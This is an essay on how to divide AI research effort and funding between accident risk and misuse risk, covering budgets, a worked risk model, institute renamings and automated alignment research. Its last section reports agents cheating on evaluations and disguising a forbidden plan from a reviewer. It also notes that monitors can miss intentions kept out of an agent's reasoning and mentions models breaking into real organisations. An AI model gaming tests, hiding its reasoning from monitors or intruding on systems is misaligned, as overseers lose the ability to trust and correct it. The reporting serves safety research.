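In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that safety research has to keep up with capabilities. More capable systems have larger effects, so both their failures and their misuse can do more harm. The safety problems are unlikely to disappear as systems improve, and developers can't solve them just by training bigger models. Society has to prepare for the largest risks well before they appear. Many of these problems have received little research, so more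 effort may bring progress.

Later models support the claim that capability alone doesn't solve these problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but about as easy to attack with prompt injection. The last step of the argument is less certain, since Bengio and colleagues themselves say they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company with a $3 billion budget would spend at least $1 billion on this work. If its budget doubled, that minimum would double too, so safety spending could keep pace with the rest of AI research. The research the paper lists covers both risks. Better oversight of models mostly prevents accidents, defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks address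 misuse, and tests for dangerous capabilities help with both. The paper doesn't say how to divide the third between accidents and misuse.

Equal growth in spending doesn't guarantee equal growth in results. Some safety research also speeds up capabilities. Training on human ratings, for example, made language models easier to use and sell. If half of the company's $1 billion safety budget goes to such work, capabilities benefit from $2.5 billion of research, and only $500 million goes to work that improves safety alone. A company could also spend its third on raising safety scores that mostly rise with general capability anyway, as the 2024 "Safetywashing" study found. The share is a useful target only if someone checks what the money funds.

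Research on safety has grown quickly, though from a small base. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output grew by 312% over that period but made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too. At three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the share of safety papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. A language model sorted the conference papers by title and abstract, using a narrower definition of safety than ETO's, so these shares aren't directly comparable with ETO's 2%.

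The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. In 2025, organisations devoted to AI safety had the equivalent of roughly 600 full-time technical staff and 500 non-technical staff, including those in policy and advocacy. Their technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year. These estimates leave out many university researchers and company employees who work on safety without calling it that.

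Donations are growing much faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund updated on 1 November, lists grants totaling about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has allocated to catastrophic risks, not specifically to AI. The totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

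Even if these donations do triple, the industry they are meant to make safer may be growing faster. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year. Developers can therefore afford to spend much more, though revenue is a poor measure of capability. Funders also can't quickly turn money into experienced researchers, because newcomers need supervision and each senior researcher can supervise only a few.

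### Dividing a budget between two risks

Whether the two kinds of research should grow in step depends on how large each risk is and how much each extra dollar reduces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophic accident and a catastrophic act of misuse each have a 4% chance of happening in a given year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.04)^2=7.84\%.$$

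A funder can afford either a programme that cuts accident risk tenfold or one that halves both accident risk and misuse risk. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe under each programme, for three starting points.

| Accident risk | Misuse risk | With neither programme | Accidents cut tenfold | Both risks halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 7.84% | 4.38% | 3.96% |
| 4% | 0.4% | 4.38% | 0.80% | 2.20% |
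| 0.4% | 4% | 4.38% | 4.04% | 2.20% |

When accident risk and misuse risk are equal, halving both is slightly better than cutting accident risk alone tenfold. When misuse risk is only 0.4%, concentrating on accidents is much better. But if the funder is wrong about which risk is larger, concentrating on accidents achieves almost nothing.

That last possibility matters because nobody has measured either risk well. Suppose the funder knows that one risk is 4% and the other 0.4%, but thinks accidents and misuse are equally likely to be the larger risk. Cutting accident risk tenfold then leaves an average total risk of 2.42%, while halving both risks leaves 2.20% whichever is larger. A funder who is sure that the risks are unequal, but doesn't know which is larger, therefore has some reason to balance the two kinds of research.

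The table uses the same cost for both programmes, which makes sense if research has diminishing returns. Suppose every $100 million halves whichever risk it goes to. Starting from 4% each, spending $200 million only on accidents leaves a total risk of 4.96%, while spending $100 million on each leaves 3.96%. If misuse starts at 0.4%, the funder should spend about $330 million on accidents before spending anything on misuse, because it takes that much to bring accident risk down to 0.4%. After that, it should split further spending equally. Under these assumptions, the funder should aim to make the remaining risks equal, which may require very unequal budgets. If each $100 million instead removed a fixed number of percentage points from either risk, spreading the money would have no particular advantage.

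Research that reduces both risks can be worth funding even when it does less for each than specialised research would, but only if both risks are large enough. For example, better monitoring of agents might cut both by 30%, while another project that costs the same halves accident risk and does nothing about misuse. If each risk starts at 4%, the monitoring leaves a total risk of 5.52% and the other project leaves 5.92%. If accident risk starts at 4% but misuse risk at only 0.4%, the monitoring leaves 3.07% and the specialised project leaves 2.39%.

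Shared causes also make it doubtful that the two risks are independent. In the extreme case, both kinds of catastrophe would always happen in the same years. If each had a 4% chance of happening in a given year, cutting the accident risk tenfold would still leave a 4% chance of a catastrophic year, because the misuse would happen anyway. Halving both risks would leave a 2% chance. The case for reducing both therefore gets stronger as the two risks become more closely correlated.

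A funder also has to consider how large the risks will be when the research is ready, not when it begins. Misuse that is rare now because the most capable models have good safeguards might become common once open-weight models catch up. Delaying all misuse research until then would save money in the short run, but the first useful results might come too late.

Progress on one risk can also depend on progress on the other. Bengio and colleagues write in *Science* that defending society against increasingly capable AI will require powerful AI-based defences, and that researchers must first learn to make those defences safe and aligned. That is a reason to do some accident research before misuse research. Qi and colleagues point to the reverse dependency, because an attacker who breaks a system's protections can also cause the kinds of harm that accident researchers are trying to prevent. Both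 papers give reasons not to let either kind of research fall too far behind, though neither asks for equal budgets.

No public source divides all spending between accident risk and misuse risk, so it is hard to tell whether the two are balanced now. Of the 2,328 conference safety papers from 2019 to 2026, about 34% were on resisting attacks, looking for weaknesses or building safeguards, and about 55% were on interpretability, alignment training or oversight of capable models. Only three were mainly about biological risk. These percentages don't fully separate misuse research from accident research, because alignment training includes teaching models to refuse criminals, and interpretability can help with either risk.

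The staff figures have the same problem. In the 2025 count, organisations classed as working on AI security had only 21 technical staff, but some of the largest groups, including AISI, test for both accident and misuse risks.

Funders also often pay for both kinds of research. Manifund lists preventing misuse as one of three AI priorities at Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that expects to give up to $100 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes defences against biological and cyber threats alongside work on the safety of models. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that supports tests of agents' hacking abilities and a study of how groups of language-model agents regulate one another.

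### One field or two?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, whose definition of AI safety covers harm from any source, give the clearest argument for a single field. They argue that a boundary between fields can hide useful work from researchers and governments, and that a single field would let everyone trying to prevent harm from AI compare projects on their merits. But they mainly want to unite researchers who study social harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, with those who study catastrophes. Their argument also applies to accidents and misuse, but they didn't examine what would be lost by merging research on the two.

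Lin and colleagues, at Ohio State University, want to keep AI safety and AI security separate. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as resisting deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They argue that because the causes differ, the two problems need different tools, experts and government rules. If people use the terms interchangeably, research effort gets diluted and funders can't tell which risk they are paying to reduce. A self-driving car may handle heavy rain well but be easy to hack, while a medical system may keep patients' records secure but give biased diagnoses.

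The two papers differ less about how to run a product than about how much it matters to define the fields separately. Lin and colleagues want the people who build and run AI systems to manage accident and misuse risks together. They recommend that teams combine AI developers, safety engineers, cybersecurity experts and social scientists, and that testers look for failures and vulnerabilities in the same exercise. Qi and colleagues also want joint management, but with two explicit aims, because the work requires different skills. Studying harm to society often takes social as well as technical knowledge, while security work requires people who can think like an attacker.

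The split between safety and security also doesn't match the split between accidents and misuse. Lin and colleagues place misuse where safety and security overlap. Suppose a terrorist downloads an open-weight model without safeguards and asks it for help. A security team that protects AI systems from attackers might think this is someone else's job, because he hasn't attacked the model. A safety team that looks for unintended behaviour might think so too, because the model is doing what its user wants. Someone has to be responsible for harm by users who have full control of a working system.

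Merging the fields can cause neglect too. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times but "security" only five, never in a discussion of AI security. The count is crude evidence, because it would miss a discussion of jailbreaks that used the word "safety" instead. The history of medical devices is more persuasive, because a broad duty to make them safe wasn't enough to ensure protection from hackers. American regulators already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022.

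American funders have sometimes paid for the two kinds of research separately. The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme supported work on reliability and unusual situations but excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". The defence research agency DARPA funded defences against such adversaries through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. A narrow programme can choose reviewers who know the subject, and neither agency has to fund everything. But Ford and colleagues, who found that errors caused by noise and adversarial examples often have the same source, would have had trouble fitting their project into either programme. A small joint programme could fund such projects without merging the two agencies' work.

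### What nuclear safety and security suggest

Nuclear power has a longer history of treating accidents and misuse separately. According to Qi and colleagues, governments negotiated separately about safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns malicious people, and the two developed different laws and ways of sharing information. The division was useful because the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, whose details could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators had to define the terms carefully, partly because Chinese and Russian each use one word, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*, for both ideas.

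Rivals who won't exchange information about attacks may still have a common interest in preventing each other's accidents. Combining accident and misuse research into one field might weaken their cooperation. If governments came to treat every discovery about AI failures as a possible weapon, they might stop sharing ordinary accident reports.

Accident research and misuse research would be harder to separate for AI than for nuclear power, however. An accident report about an AI agent can show attackers exactly what to type, whereas a technique for stopping a reactor from overheating may reveal little about how to get past the guards. Even for nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the safety and security communities would benefit from collaborating more. The nuclear precedent is therefore a better argument for separate rules on sensitive information than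 for separate research communities.

Some funders are trying to get rival AI companies to share even sensitive information. Manifund describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million, announced by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for starting supervised inspections between leading laboratories. The inspections would look for leaks and for ways AI agents could escape test environments. A thief and an escaping AI agent might both exploit the same weaknesses.

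### What the institutes' new names changed

The UK and US governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, and the changes seem to favour misuse research over accident research. In February, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. In June, the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus its national security evaluations on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

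People had disagreed about the American institute's scope before the change. Qi and colleagues describe a panel where some people worried that the definition of AI safety was growing too broad, while others replied that the institute needed a broader definition to meet its safety aims.

Britain's AISI kept researching accidents after its name changed. It tests what criminals could do with new models, but its researchers have also tried to reproduce Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment and study whether monitors can catch misbehaving agents. It runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million backed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, according to Manifund. It also provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers both malicious use and malfunctions. The new name could still affect who applies to work there and which projects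 ministers defend when money is short, so it may matter more in future than it has so far.

### Can automated researchers keep up?

If there are too few experienced people to expand both kinds of research, AI might do some of the work. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the possibility that models, which already help to develop their successors, could also help to align them. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported an experiment on ten kinds of failure in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Most concern a model's own behaviour, such as deception, reward hacking and making claims that a source doesn't support. Two, jailbreaks and prompt injection, involve an attacker.

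For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one powerful chip. A separate program then tested the result on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

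$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}.$$

A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of its gap. The program combined the results by multiplying them and taking the geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. This discouraged agents from ignoring a difficult benchmark. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents could read each other's results and try again for up to 48 hours.

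According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a multi-turn test with an automated auditor, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour.

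That comparison favours the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability checks, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

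A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on tests of all ten failures together. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. These figures cover only the ten failures, so they don't show that a short automated search can replace the rest of that training.

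A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents tested the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. In others, they copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the reported methods came from cheating. But the monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and an agent more determined to cheat could keep its intentions out of that reasoning.

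The results are probably better evidence about accidents than about misuse. To improve resistance to jailbreaks, the agents trained a model against benchmarks that used three kinds of attack: a string of odd characters, a role-play and a reworded request. The hidden benchmark tested whether the improvement extended beyond those benchmarks. Real attackers, though, adapt to the defences they meet. An automated search could include an attacker that also adapts, but each attempt would then take longer.

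Chen and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with serious accidents. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a single repair could take many long runs. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Suppose AI does measurable research ten times as fast as people do but can't help with the rest. If 90% of capabilities research is measurable, capabilities research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. If only half of safety research is measurable, it goes 1.8 times as fast, and the gap between the two grows.

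Agents also have no target to optimise for until somebody recognises a failure and builds a test for it. When Anthropic reviewed its models' break-ins at real organisations, it found that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Automated researchers can now work on the problem only because the break-ins had already happened.
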